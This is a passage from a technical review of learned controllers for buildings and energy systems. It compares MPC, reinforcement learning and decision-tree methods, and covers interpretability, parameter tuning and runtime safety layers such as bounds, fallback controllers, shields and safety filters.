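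Testing a controller in only part of a building often overestimates its energy savings (*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, 2026). If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heaters have to replace it. In commercial buildings, tests of a few rooms or floors reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for whole buildings.

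Some researchers compare a real controller with a simulated baseline, and they tend to report higher savings. This may be because the simulation's errors can be as large as the 10–20% that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also tune these simulations by hand and may unintentionally make the baseline look worse. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals.

After excluding the doubtful tests, Khabbazi and colleagues found average cost savings of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, giving longer tests more weight. These averages combine MPC and RL, so they don't show which is better. The Indiana trial would meet all three criteria because it compared measured results for a whole house over several weeks, but its two controllers ran in different winters.

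Researchers can avoid the weather problem by testing controllers in identical buildings, but few have access to such a site. In *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, Langner, Kovačević and colleagues used three identical buildings in Karlsruhe, Germany, to compare MPC with fuzzy logic, a type of rule-based control in which a rule can apply partially.

### Seven methods in a simulated office

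Simulation lets researchers compare more methods under identical conditions. An older example, *From Model-Based to Model-Free* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, compared seven methods on a simulated five-zone office that needed only cooling. One was a theoretical optimum, calculated for the whole day at once. The others were hand-written rules, MPC, MPC with a simplified model, a version of the simplified MPC that learned to estimate costs beyond its horizon, PPO, and differentiable predictive control.

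The researchers trained the learned controllers on July weather and tested all the controllers on August weather. The best method depended on the electricity contract. When electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 18:00, differentiable predictive control came within 1.8% of the optimal cost. With hourly market prices, its cost was 3.4% above the optimum, compared with 3.5% for MPC with a four-hour horizon. With a strict limit on afternoon power use, simplified MPC did best but cost 65% more than the optimum. PPO generally had the highest costs among the advanced controllers, though it beat MPC with a short horizon.

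August included several days hotter than any in the training data. On the hottest, under the power limit, the optimal plan had a cost of 622, compared with 2,419 for simplified MPC, 3,842 for differentiable predictive control and 4,305 for PPO. MPC did badly because it planned only four hours ahead, whereas the optimal plan started cooling at midnight. An engineer could identify that cause from the horizon setting. The learned policies also cooled the building before the limit took effect, but not enough for such a hot day.

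With the fixed daily tariff, the learned policies started cooling the building before the expensive period because they had learned the time of day when this was worthwhile. Like the imaginary heating policy that responded only to the clock, they did not take the electricity price as an input, so they would need retraining if the utility moved the expensive period.

The study assumed perfect forecasts and gave the standard MPC controller an exact model of the building. MPC in a real building has neither, so the results probably overstate its performance. The computing times are more informative. With a four-hour horizon, MPC took 434 seconds to control a simulated day, or about 1.5 seconds per five-minute step. After four hours of training, PPO took only 1.4 seconds for the whole day, but both are fast enough for an office like this one.

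### Two commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail trials of RL at two large cooling plants. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and the building-controls company Trane ran the trials. One plant supplied chilled water to several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

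In each three-month trial, RL and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. RL used about 9% less energy than the rules on the campus and 13% less in the complex. Trane's rules were a fairly strong baseline, because the team had improved them before the trials.

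The controller made a decision every five minutes. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. For each one, neural networks predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest values of 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. The software discarded any combination likely to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried another promising one to learn more.

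This system kept the energy objective and the limits outside its neural networks, much as MPC does, whereas a policy network turns observations directly into actions. In principle, an engineer could lower a temperature limit and affect the next decision without retraining, as long as the networks already predicted that temperature. The savings are therefore good evidence for combining learned predictions with explicit limits, but weaker evidence for policies that learn their objectives during training.

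Luo and colleagues chose this design partly because they doubted that they could train a policy network to satisfy so many limits without carefully tuning the reward. They also used a fixed planning period instead of a discount factor because facility managers found it easier to understand.

### Finding out what the engineers wanted

The cooling plants had 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on measurements. Facility managers could look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but they had never needed to write down every limit in advance. Some limits were simple, such as not switching chillers on and off more than once every two hours, but one temperature limit was a nested formula that combined six other values.

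The constraints sometimes conflicted, leaving the RL controller with no permitted action, so the team had to work out with Trane which ones were necessary. Luo and colleagues also compared the RL controller's decisions with those of the existing rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that the RL controller would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it, so the team relaxed those constraints. In other cases, a limit was so tight that both controllers broke it.

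This is direct evidence from real plants that people revise their objectives after seeing how a controller behaves. The managers also found it very hard to set a penalty for breaking a limit, which fits the finding that people can judge examples more easily than they can choose weights. Being able to change individual constraints was therefore useful from the start, not just when a tariff or a tenant changed years later.

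The controller also contained rules of its own. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but switching a chiller on or off affected the plant for at least two hours. The team therefore wrote rules to set the number of chillers running and left the remaining settings to the learned part.

### Testing a network by its responses

The first networks predicted energy use accurately but ignored the controller's actions. The old rules had rarely varied some settings, so the networks could predict well from the weather and the cooling demand alone. This made them useless for choosing settings, and the usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal the problem.

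The engineers found it by testing relationships they already understood. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one when cooling demand is low, but can use less when demand is high. The team changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. They wrote a few dozen such tests, and the average result became the main criterion for installing a new network. They were willing to accept a larger overall prediction error in return.

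They then limited each network's inputs to the most relevant measurements and trained only on data from days when RL was in control, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. The tests let engineers predict roughly how the network would respond without understanding its parameters. Their main weakness is that they cover only the relationships somebody thought to test.

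The team also explained some of the RL controller's better decisions by comparing them with those of the rules. RL often ran the cooling towers harder, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers. It also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F too high, so the controller set a target of 47 °F to get water at the 45 °F that the limit allowed.

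Compensating for the sensor saved energy, but it could hide the fault from maintenance staff. If a technician recalibrated the thermometer, the same request would produce water above the limit until the networks learned the sensor's new behaviour. The team retrained them every day, but on all the data collected so far, so one day of new readings might not be enough to correct them.

Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of their changes helped, because testing different versions in the plants would have taken too long. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

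### Data centres and other systems

The cooling-plant controller grew out of software for Google's data centres, and published accounts differ on whether that software is RL. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as RL. Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions, and chooses the settings that use the least energy within safety limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the software is not a form of predictive control.

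Luo and colleagues, who include Google and DeepMind researchers, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which supports calling that controller RL. The label makes little practical difference to an engineer, because under either name the controller predicts the consequences of its options and applies the limits separately. The engineer can therefore inspect the predictions and change the limits.

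*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* also describes a system that manages cooling for the telecommunications company TELUS, at sites where cooling uses about 40% of the energy. In 2020, RL agents trained in a digital twin took over control of the heating and cooling in a 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe.

All these examples involve heating or cooling, where temperatures usually change slowly enough for people or simpler controllers to step in. Tu and colleagues tested their power-grid policies only in simulation. Good results in a cooling plant are weak evidence that a controller would work on a real power grid, water network or traffic signals, where faults may spread faster and affect people far from the equipment.

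### Did anyone test the engineers?

None of these trials tested whether maintenance staff could understand the controllers. In Indiana, only the researchers who had built the model read its parameters. At the cooling plants, engineers helped write the constraints and tests, but nobody measured how well an operator could predict the controller's next action or diagnose a fault. In *Lessons Learned from Data-Driven Building Control Experiments*, Di Natale, Lian and colleagues (2022) compared two predictive methods with deep RL on data requirements, ease of use, computation and robustness. They drew on their own experience of running experiments in buildings, which may not reflect that of a technician seeing the controller for the first time.

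A direct test would not need months of operation. Researchers could give technicians the records from a day with a known fault, such as a thermometer that reads 2 °F too high, and measure how often and how quickly they find it with each type of controller. They could also ask the technicians to make a building slightly warmer in the evening and predict the effect on the rest of the day, then check the prediction in a simulator. The test would need technicians who had not built the controllers. Even the builders of the Indiana controller could not explain why it had stopped counting the heat pump's electricity as a cost.

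## Can a learned controller be made readable?

A learned controller can be readable if it is a small decision tree or an MPC controller with learned settings. Explaining a neural network's actions afterward is less useful, because the engineer still has nothing to edit. Readable controllers can also mislead, since training may give a setting called "heat capacity" a value that bears little relation to the building's actual heat capacity.

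### Shapley values

One common kind of post-hoc explanation uses Shapley values to assign each of the policy's inputs a share of the action. Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 to divide a joint gain fairly among players in a game.

Suppose a policy in the example house supplies 10 kW of heat at 16:30, when the house is at 20 °C. At a reference point, noon and 20.5 °C, it supplies 5 kW. To divide the extra 5 kW between the two inputs, the software also runs the policy on the mixed cases:

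| Time | Temperature (°C) | Heat (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20.5 | 5 |
| 16:30 | 20.5 | 8 |
| 12:00 | 20.0 | 6 |
| 16:30 | 20.0 | 10 |

Changing the time adds 3 kW if done before changing the temperature and 4 kW if done after, so the time's Shapley value is the average, 3.5 kW. Changing the temperature adds 1 or 2 kW, so its Shapley value is 1.5 kW. The two values always add up to the total difference. With n inputs, the software averages over every order of changing them, which requires 2ⁿ combinations. For 21 inputs that is about 2 million, so in practice the software samples some of them.

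The engineer now knows that the time of day accounts for most of the extra heat, but this doesn't help much if the occupants find the house too warm at five o'clock. The network has no time-of-day setting to adjust, and 3.5 kW could be too much, too little or right. The result also depends on the reference point. If the reference point were 16:30 the day before, the time of day would contribute nothing.

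Related inputs cause a further problem. If the policy also observed the electricity price, the software would have to combine an evening hour with a midday price. That combination may never have occurred in training, so the policy's response to it reveals little about normal operation.

### An explained battery controller

In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) copied their policies into decision trees and tested what happened when they removed individual inputs. They decided against Shapley values, arguing that a policy's actions depend on whole sequences of states, which makes such attributions unstable.

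Their policies controlled a battery in an office building with solar panels, on a campus in Karlsruhe, Germany. They trained six RL algorithms on measurements from summer 2024 and tested them on the last fifth of the data. The best policy, trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method related to PPO, scored 568, which they describe as profit in euros relative to the existing controller.

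The decision tree copied from this policy makes at most five checks before choosing an action. One easily understood rule is to discharge the battery when it is more than 90% full. But the tree scored only 29, about 5% of the network's gain, so it must differ from the network in many of the decisions that made money. Butt and colleagues conclude that the tree can't replace the network, though they suggest it could replace the existing controller.

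Butt and colleagues also copied the existing controller into a tree, which scored −1,420, while the controller scored 0 by definition. Because this tree only charged or discharged the battery, they infer that the controller never left the battery idle. But when they compare the controller's actions with those of A2C, they describe the controller as idle at night, so the tree was apparently wrong about the controller, although it was easy to read.

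An extracted tree also depends on the data the policy is run on. On the real measurements, the most important inputs in the A2C tree were the battery's charge and power, the current and forecast prices, and humidity. When the same policy ran on a simulated year, the new tree relied mainly on the battery's charge and solar generation. Either tree alone gives a partial picture of the policy.

Butt and colleagues tested the inputs by removing one at a time and retraining. The table gives some of the resulting scores for A2C and PPO.

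| Input removed | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 |
| Battery charge | −294 | −368 |
| Electricity price | 31 | 310 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 |
| Current demand | 591 | 436 |
| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |

The battery's charge clearly matters. The other results are harder to believe. Humidity seems as important as the price for A2C, while PPO does better without either. Each case has only one score, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. Each score also comes from a newly trained policy, so the humidity score indicates whether a policy can perform well without humidity data, but not how the original policy used it.

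Of the four tests of interpretability, these methods help most with tracing faults. If they showed that the policy depended unexpectedly on humidity, an engineer would have a reason to check the humidity sensor or the training data. A tree copy may also help to predict the policy's response in familiar conditions. The network is no more readable than before, and correcting it still requires retraining. Butt and colleagues didn't test whether their explanations helped people because they considered that beyond the scope of the study.

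### Copying a network into a tree

An engineer could install the tree in place of the network, so that the tree controls the building instead of just explaining the network. But a good copy is hard to make. If the tree learns only from states that the network visited, one early mistake can take the building into states for which the tree has no training examples.

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, deals with this by training the tree on the states it reaches when it runs, including those its own mistakes lead to. It runs the current tree, computes the network's action for each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. It repeats this several times and keeps the best tree.

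VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action costs more, so the tree can use its few questions on those decisions. At 16:00 in the example house, holding the temperature costs 13 cents more than preheating. If the wrong choice at another hour costs one cent more, VIPER gives the 16:00 decision 13 times the weight.

Even so, a decision tree may be badly suited to imitating a neural network. In *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems*, Ruddick (2026) found only two notable studies that used machine learning to produce decision trees for energy management. In one, the tree copied an MPC controller, and in the other it copied a neural network for ventilation. Ruddick argues that a tree trained directly on the task might do just as well by behaving differently from either.

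A symbolic policy is a short formula instead of a tree. Software searches through combinations of inputs, numbers and operations for one that controls the system well. How useful the formula is depends on which inputs it contains. For the example house, a search might find that the best preheat is roughly 5g/(6w), where g is the price gap and w the comfort weight. An engineer could then enter the price gap of a new tariff. But if every training day had the same tariff, the search could return a fixed preheat of 0.8 °C, which would have the same drawbacks as the hand-written preheating rule.

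### How TreeC searches for a tree

Ruddick's method, TreeC, searches for decision trees directly. It learns only from the total score of a whole simulation, not from a reward after each action, so it doesn't use RL.

A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions becomes a list of 61 numbers: 20 to select the inputs, 20 thresholds and 21 actions. For a heating test, the software generated 16 such lists at a time, simulated two weeks of heating with each, and used the best to guide the next 16. It stopped after 150 rounds. Because the search involves chance, Ruddick ran it five times and kept the tree with the best score.

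The software then removes every branch that the simulation never used. A later version also removes branches that make almost no difference to the score. The trees in Ruddick's thesis end up with zero to four questions.

The heating search took 12,000 simulations, which ran in about six hours on 80 parallel threads. On a single thread, they would have taken almost three weeks. TreeC therefore needs a fast and accurate simulator, and it can't learn during operation.

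### TreeC compared with rules, MPC and RL

The heating test used the simulated house in Brussels, with three electricity tariffs and two two-week periods. For each of the six combinations, Ruddick measured how far each controller's cost and discomfort were above the lowest values that any controller achieved for each. The table gives the averages.

| Controller | Extra cost (€ per m²) | Extra discomfort (degree-hours) |
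|---|---|---|
| RL and MPC combined | 0.018 | 3.4 |
| TreeC | 0.033 | 0.4 |
| MPC | 0.037 | 2.9 |
| Rules | 0.208 | 6.1 |
| RL | 0.266 | 24.4 |

For the whole house, the extra cost over two weeks was about €6 with TreeC, €7 with MPC, €40 with rules and €51 with RL. Perfect forecasts should have helped the MPC controllers, but the MPC figure is an average that includes versions with horizons as short as three hours, while TreeC's results come from the best of several searches. The best MPC controllers matched TreeC in four of the six cases and were slightly cheaper in the other two.

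With a constant electricity price, all the tree did was keep the house at about 21.2 °C, just above the 21 °C minimum for occupied hours. Part of TreeC's advantage over the rule-based controller may therefore come from a better temperature target, which an engineer could have set without machine learning.

Ruddick also tested TreeC on a simulated electricity grid, using a score that combines wasted energy and broken limits, where lower is better. TreeC scored 19.2, compared with 14.4 for MPC with perfect forecasts and 127.7 for MPC that assumed conditions would stay constant. PPO scored 120.9. Soft actor-critic scored 35.6 across all training runs and 16.2 without the four that failed. Ruddick considers the lower figure fairer, since TreeC also discards its worst searches.

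Six trees controlled the grid. The tree for the battery's power charged the battery at 16.2 MW when no electric cars were charging. Otherwise, it charged the battery at 2.9 MW if the wind farm could produce more than 23.7 MW, and discharged it at 7.1 MW if not. These rules are easy to follow, but to keep the diagrams simple, Ruddick left out branches that the trees had used ten times or fewer during the evaluation. Those branches may be the ones needed in an emergency, so an engineer should ask for the full tree.

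The third comparison used real batteries and solar panels. At a laboratory in Zellik, Belgium, Ruddick and colleagues built the electrical circuits of four houses, using electric heaters in place of appliances and car chargers. The team swapped four controllers between the houses every day for 48 days between April and June 2024. There was no room heating to control, so the comparison covers cost but not comfort.

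| Controller | Cost on real equipment (€) | Cost in a simulation of the same days (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 171.7 | 166.6 |
| TreeC | 171.7 | 169.9 |
| MPC | 172.8 | 157.8 |
| RL | 216.1 | 208.6 |

A simulated MPC controller with perfect forecasts would have reduced the cost to about €138, so all four could have done better. The RL result is weak evidence of the method's potential, because the policy began by imitating the rules and then learned on the equipment, with only 12 days in each house.

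Ruddick found the cause of TreeC's result by reading the trees. In three of the houses, the battery charged from the grid when electricity was cheap and otherwise stored spare solar power. In the remaining house, it charged from midnight until 15:00. This may have made sense from January to March, when Ruddick collected the training data, but in spring it meant buying electricity that the solar panels would soon have supplied for free. In simulation, replacing that one tree with the ordinary battery rule saved €10.50, enough to make TreeC cheaper than the rules.

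The faults in MPC took longer to find. After a meter failed, for example, its readings reached the forecasting software in the wrong order. The software predicted solar power at midnight, and the controller charged a car too fast. The cost function and limits were correct, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Ruddick had to simulate the controller to find it.

Reading the tree helped explain the poor performance after the trial, but being readable hadn't kept the tree from being installed. To prevent that, someone who knows enough about solar panels in May to spot the problem has to read the controller before installation and object.

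### Rudin's argument and the size of trees

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Rudin pointed out that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputed the assumption that interpretable models perform worse. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, many different models often perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

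The results from Karlsruhe and Brussels support different parts of this argument. One decision tree explained the existing battery controller unfaithfully, making it seem that the controller was never idle. In the heating test, a very small tree performed about as well as MPC.

The usual objection is that trees are readable only when they are small. A tree with up to five successive tests can have 32 leaves, and one with up to ten can have 1,024, which makes it as hard to read as a large explicit MPC table. Small trees also offer few actions, since each leaf normally sets one fixed value.

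This limit affected TreeC in the CityLearn Challenge 2022, a competition to manage batteries in groups of simulated buildings. TreeC came seventh of the 41 entrants in the final evaluation, with a score of 0.853, where lower is better. Another team trained neural networks with a similar kind of search and came second with 0.812. Ruddick attributes the difference to neural networks being able to represent more complicated behaviour. Rudin's claim therefore seems right for a single heat pump but less certain for a group of buildings.

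A small tree does well on the four tests. An engineer can read it, follow any set of inputs to an action, find the branch that caused a fault, and change the action at the end of that branch without affecting the others. Changing an objective is harder because the tree, like the preheating rule, contains thresholds but not the trade-off that produced them. Changing the comfort weight therefore requires searching for a new tree.

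### Letting RL tune an MPC controller

Combining MPC with RL gave the lowest cost in the heating test, and another combination won the CityLearn Challenge. One way to combine them is to make MPC the policy and let RL adjust its settings. According to *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025), these settings can include the horizon, the weights, the model parameters and the value given to the final state. The paper lists heavier computation and additional safety risks among the drawbacks.

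The installed controller still has a model, a cost function and limits. Banker and Mesbah argue that this makes it interpretable and modular, because engineers can replace one component, such as the model, without rebuilding the rest. Training can also start from an engineer's best estimates instead of random numbers.

A learned controller is easier to read if its settings stay fixed after training. Reiter and colleagues distinguish controllers with constant settings from those in which a neural network chooses new ones at every step. An engineer who reads a constant comfort weight of $0.20 knows it will be the same tomorrow. If a network chooses the weight, the engineer can still read its current value but can't easily predict the next one.

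### Differentiating through the optimisation

To improve a setting, the learning algorithm needs to know how a small change in it would affect the controller's action. For the example house, this takes one line of algebra. At the best preheat d, a little more heating neither raises nor lowers the cost:

0.333 − 2(w + 0.017)d = 0

If w changes slightly, d has to change so that the equation still holds. Differentiating gives

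∂d/∂w = −d / (w + 0.017)

With w at $0.20, the best preheat is about 0.77 °C and the derivative is about −3.5, so raising w by one cent lowers the preheat by about 0.035 °C. Suppose measurements in the real house show that each degree of preheating costs 4 cents a day more than it is worth. Raising w by one cent then saves about 0.14 cents a day, so the algorithm raises w a little and measures again.

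Larger problems work the same way, except that the single equation becomes the KKT conditions, the full set of equations that the best plan satisfies. The computer finds the derivatives by solving a system of linear equations. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *DiffTune-MPC* to learn cost functions in simulation. They adjusted each cost function according to how the controlled system performed, which can differ from the cost of the plan because the controller keeps replanning.

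The method can't always correct a wrong weight. If w is $0.10, for example, the 21 °C limit determines the preheat, so the derivative is zero and the algorithm leaves w unchanged. Reiter and colleagues add that many solvers don't yet supply these derivatives. Alternatively, RL can treat the whole MPC controller as part of the environment and learn by trying different settings, but this usually takes many more trials.

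### The right policy from a wrong model

Sébastien Gros and Mario Zanon proved in 2020 that an MPC controller with a wrong model can still choose the best actions if someone adjusts its cost function suitably. Let Q*(s, a) be the true total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V*(s) be the lowest total cost from state s. If the wrong model predicts that a will lead to state f(s, a), the adjusted cost of one step is

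ℓ(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · V*(f(s, a))

A controller that plans one step ahead adds the cost of the predicted final state, γ · V*(f(s, a)). The two V* terms cancel and leave Q*(s, a), so the action with the lowest planned cost is also the best one in reality. With longer horizons, the V* terms at intermediate steps cancel too, much as they do in reward shaping. The proof relies on V* staying finite in the states the model predicts.

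At 16:00, the controller in the example house can heat at full power for an hour or hold 20 °C. The true cost up to 18:00 is 53 cents for full power and 67 cents for holding. If the model's heat capacity is 10 kWh/°C instead of 5, it predicts that full power will warm the house to only 20.5 °C. The controller plans one hour ahead and is given the true cost of the following hour for each temperature at 17:00: 50 cents at 20 °C, 25 cents at 20.5 °C and nothing at 21 °C.

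| Planned cost (cents) | Full power | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 53 + 0 = 53 | 17 + 50 = 67 |
| Wrong model, original cost function | 43 + 25 = 68 | 17 + 50 = 67 |
| Wrong model, adjusted cost function | 28 + 25 = 53 | 17 + 50 = 67 |

The wrong model makes the controller hold the temperature, which costs 13 cents more than it should. Reducing the cost of full power to 28 cents corrects the decision without correcting the model.

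The theorem guarantees that a suitable cost function exists, but not that a particular formula can represent it. *Learning-based MPC from Big Data Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this on a simple tracking task. A learned quadratic cost made up for small errors in the model but not for large ones. Learning the cost and the model together gave nearly optimal results at every level of error.

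### When settings lose their meaning

In the adjusted plan, an hour at full power costs 28 cents, although the electricity alone costs 33 cents. If RL can change only the comfort weight w, it has to set w to −$0.10 per degree-hour to bring the cost down to 28 cents. Taken literally, this weight means that the occupants would pay to be too warm. It makes sense only as a correction for the wrong heat capacity, and nothing in the settings file connects the weight to that error.

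The correction also fails when conditions change. If the peak price falls to $0.20, holding the temperature costs 50 cents and preheating costs 53, so the controller should hold. With the tuned weight, it calculates 45 cents for preheating and preheats. If a technician then fixes the incorrect heat capacity, the calculated cost of preheating falls to 23 cents, and the controller favors preheating by an even wider margin.

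Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that when training changes an MPC controller purely to improve its performance, the controller can lose its explainability, safety and ability to adapt, particularly if the model or constraints may change. An engineer can still predict its actions by running the optimiser, but tracing a fault is harder because one wrong number may offset another, and correcting only one of them can make the controller perform worse.

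The same question arises in traffic control. *Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for Highway Ramp Metering* (2023) used RL to tune an MPC controller for the traffic lights that let cars onto a motorway. The model's parameters have familiar names, such as free-flow speed and critical density, the density at which the road carries the most traffic. In simulation, learning the critical density along with another parameter improved performance, while learning the free-flow speed did not. The improvement alone doesn't prove that the learned density matches the road's real one, so a traffic engineer would need to check it before using it to plan a new lane.

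### Keeping the settings meaningful

One remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for wrong predictions to the training objective. In the example house, where the model predicts 20.5 °C but the thermometer shows 21 °C, the penalty pushes the model's heat capacity towards its true value. Once the heat capacity is correct, the comfort weight no longer has to compensate for the error. *Performance-Driven Controller Tuning via Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this on a vehicle controller. The penalty made the model more accurate and hardly changed the final performance. If the same is true of buildings, the penalty would keep the model accurate with little effect on performance.

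Another is to restrict what RL may change. Banker and Mesbah suggest fixing the components that engineers know with certainty and limiting others to forms that agree with physics. A rule that w can't be negative would exclude −$0.10, just as a similar bound would have excluded the negative solar gain in the Indiana house. Bounds can't catch every error, however. A weight of $0.16 is enough to correct the decision at 16:00 and looks reasonable, but the occupants' real weight is $0.20. A setting that ends training exactly at its bound is worth checking, because it may be compensating for a fault elsewhere.

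Engineers can also give each component its own training goal, which Reiter and colleagues call aligned learning. They train the model to predict the system and the final-state value to estimate costs beyond the horizon, while the cost function normally comes from the application. The comfort weight then stays as people set it. This keeps the controller easier to interpret and adapt, but it may need a more detailed model, and therefore more computing during operation, to perform as well.

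If a parameter has a physical meaning, an engineer can check it by experiment. With the heating off and 0 °C outside, the example house cools from 20 °C to about 19 °C in an hour, while the model with the wrong heat capacity predicts 19.5 °C. The engineer can't check the comfort weight this way, so they need a record of its value before training and have to ask the occupants whether the new value is acceptable.

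## How do fixed limits and fallbacks contain a controller that cannot be fully read?

The owner of the example house may not need to understand a learned policy if a simpler component can stop it from letting the house get too cold. This component sits between the policy and the equipment. It checks each proposed action, then passes it on, changes it, or hands control to a simpler controller. Constrained RL, by contrast, limits average violations during training and doesn't check individual actions afterwards.

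This works best when the policy is supervisory, because the device-level loops leave less for the extra component to check.

### Bounds and masks

The simplest protection is a bound on the controller's actions. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* reports that a fixed layer in the Indiana trial rejected any setpoint below 17 °C from either controller. A mask instead removes individual options, such as restarting the heat pump within ten minutes of a stop.

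Engineers can set these limits knowing little about the plant beyond what the equipment tolerates. But a limit on an action doesn't always limit the result. If the heat pump in the example house must always supply at least 5 kW, that is enough to keep the house at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, but at −4 °C the house needs 6 kW to stay that warm.

Limits on results have to rely on predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the controller at the two commercial cooling plants therefore kept a safety margin, and that the existing controller took over if no safe action remained.

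*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter set of limits for cooling valves in hotels. A valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, and another rule prevents frequent small movements. If a unit's measured violation rate reaches 60%, the software takes control away from the policy. None of these rules has learned parameters, so retraining the policy each night can't weaken them.

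The 60% threshold is lenient and would catch a policy that fails persistently, but not one that performs badly for a single afternoon. The limit on movement also slows correct actions, since a closed valve takes 50 minutes to open fully. The policy has run on 104 units since September 2026, but only in shadow mode, where the software records its commands without carrying them out. The movement limit has barely been needed so far, and there are no results yet with the policy in control.

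### Fallback controllers

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Suppose the fallback in the example house is a thermostat, it is 0 °C outside, and the monitor checks every five minutes. With the heating off, the house cools by about 0.08 °C between checks, so the monitor can let the policy run down to about 20.1 °C. With hourly checks, it would have to stop the policy from turning the heating off below 21.05 °C, and the whole permitted range is below that temperature.

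Engineers therefore need to know which states the fallback can recover from and where the policy's next action will take the system, but not how the policy works.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They calculated the recoverable states beforehand, which took about 100 minutes for each fallback setting. On the robot, the monitor's check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds between decisions.

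They then injected faults into the main controller. In simulations that used the same equations as the calculation, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs. The real robot needed a much longer prediction. The table totals the real robot's results on circular paths, for two fallback settings used separately and together.

| Prediction (seconds) | Takeovers by the fallback | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation (m) |
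|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 |

The equations left out wheel slip and motor delays. Looking further ahead made up for this, but the researchers found the right distance by testing, so the original proof doesn't cover it.

In a final test, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and the monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs on an urban track, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track. Three runs are too few to estimate how often rare failures occur.

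Switching to a fallback can itself cause violations. The three violations with the 0.5-second prediction all happened when both fallback settings were available, and Jäger and colleagues trace them to switches directly to the faster setting. Returning control to the policy too soon can also cause problems. If the monitor in the example house did so as soon as the temperature rose above 20.1 °C, the policy could turn the heating off again, and the two controllers would alternate every few minutes. Waiting until 20.5 °C prevents this. If the fallback is a PID controller, its integral term must not accumulate error while the policy has control, or integral windup may make it overshoot.

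The monitor can also react to the policy's uncertainty. Nowé (2025), in *When RL and Control meet*, describes a PID controller that takes over when the learned controller is uncertain or out of bounds. A technician can check a temperature limit with a thermometer, but has no comparable way to check an uncertainty estimate.

### Shields

Some requirements concern sequences of events, such as "once the heat pump stops, it stays off for at least half an hour". Engineers can write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. To enforce them during operation, a shield monitors the controller's actions and corrects unsafe ones (*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, 2026).

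Software can build the shield by working backwards from the states that break a requirement. Suppose the example house must stay above 20 °C and the heat pump must stay off for at least half an hour after each stop. At 20.3 °C, stopping breaks neither requirement immediately, but the house would cool to about 19.8 °C before the heat pump could restart. The shield therefore forbids stopping below about 20.5 °C. If the minimum off time were an hour, the shield would never allow a stop, because even a house at 21 °C would cool to just under 20 °C. This result would show an engineer before installation that the two requirements are barely compatible.

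To build a shield this way, engineers need a simplified model that has a limited number of states and covers every way the plant and weather might respond. One room with ten temperature levels is easy to model, but eight such rooms have 100 million combinations of levels.

### The filter calculation

A safety filter can correct an action without replacing the policy. Suppose the example house is at 20.1 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and the policy proposes no heat for the next hour. The filter uses the house equation to predict the result:

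20.1 + (1/5) · [(0 − 20.1)/4 + 0] = 19.1 °C

This is below the limit, so the filter finds the smallest amount of heat q that satisfies

20.1 + (1/5) · [(0 − 20.1)/4 + q] ≥ 20

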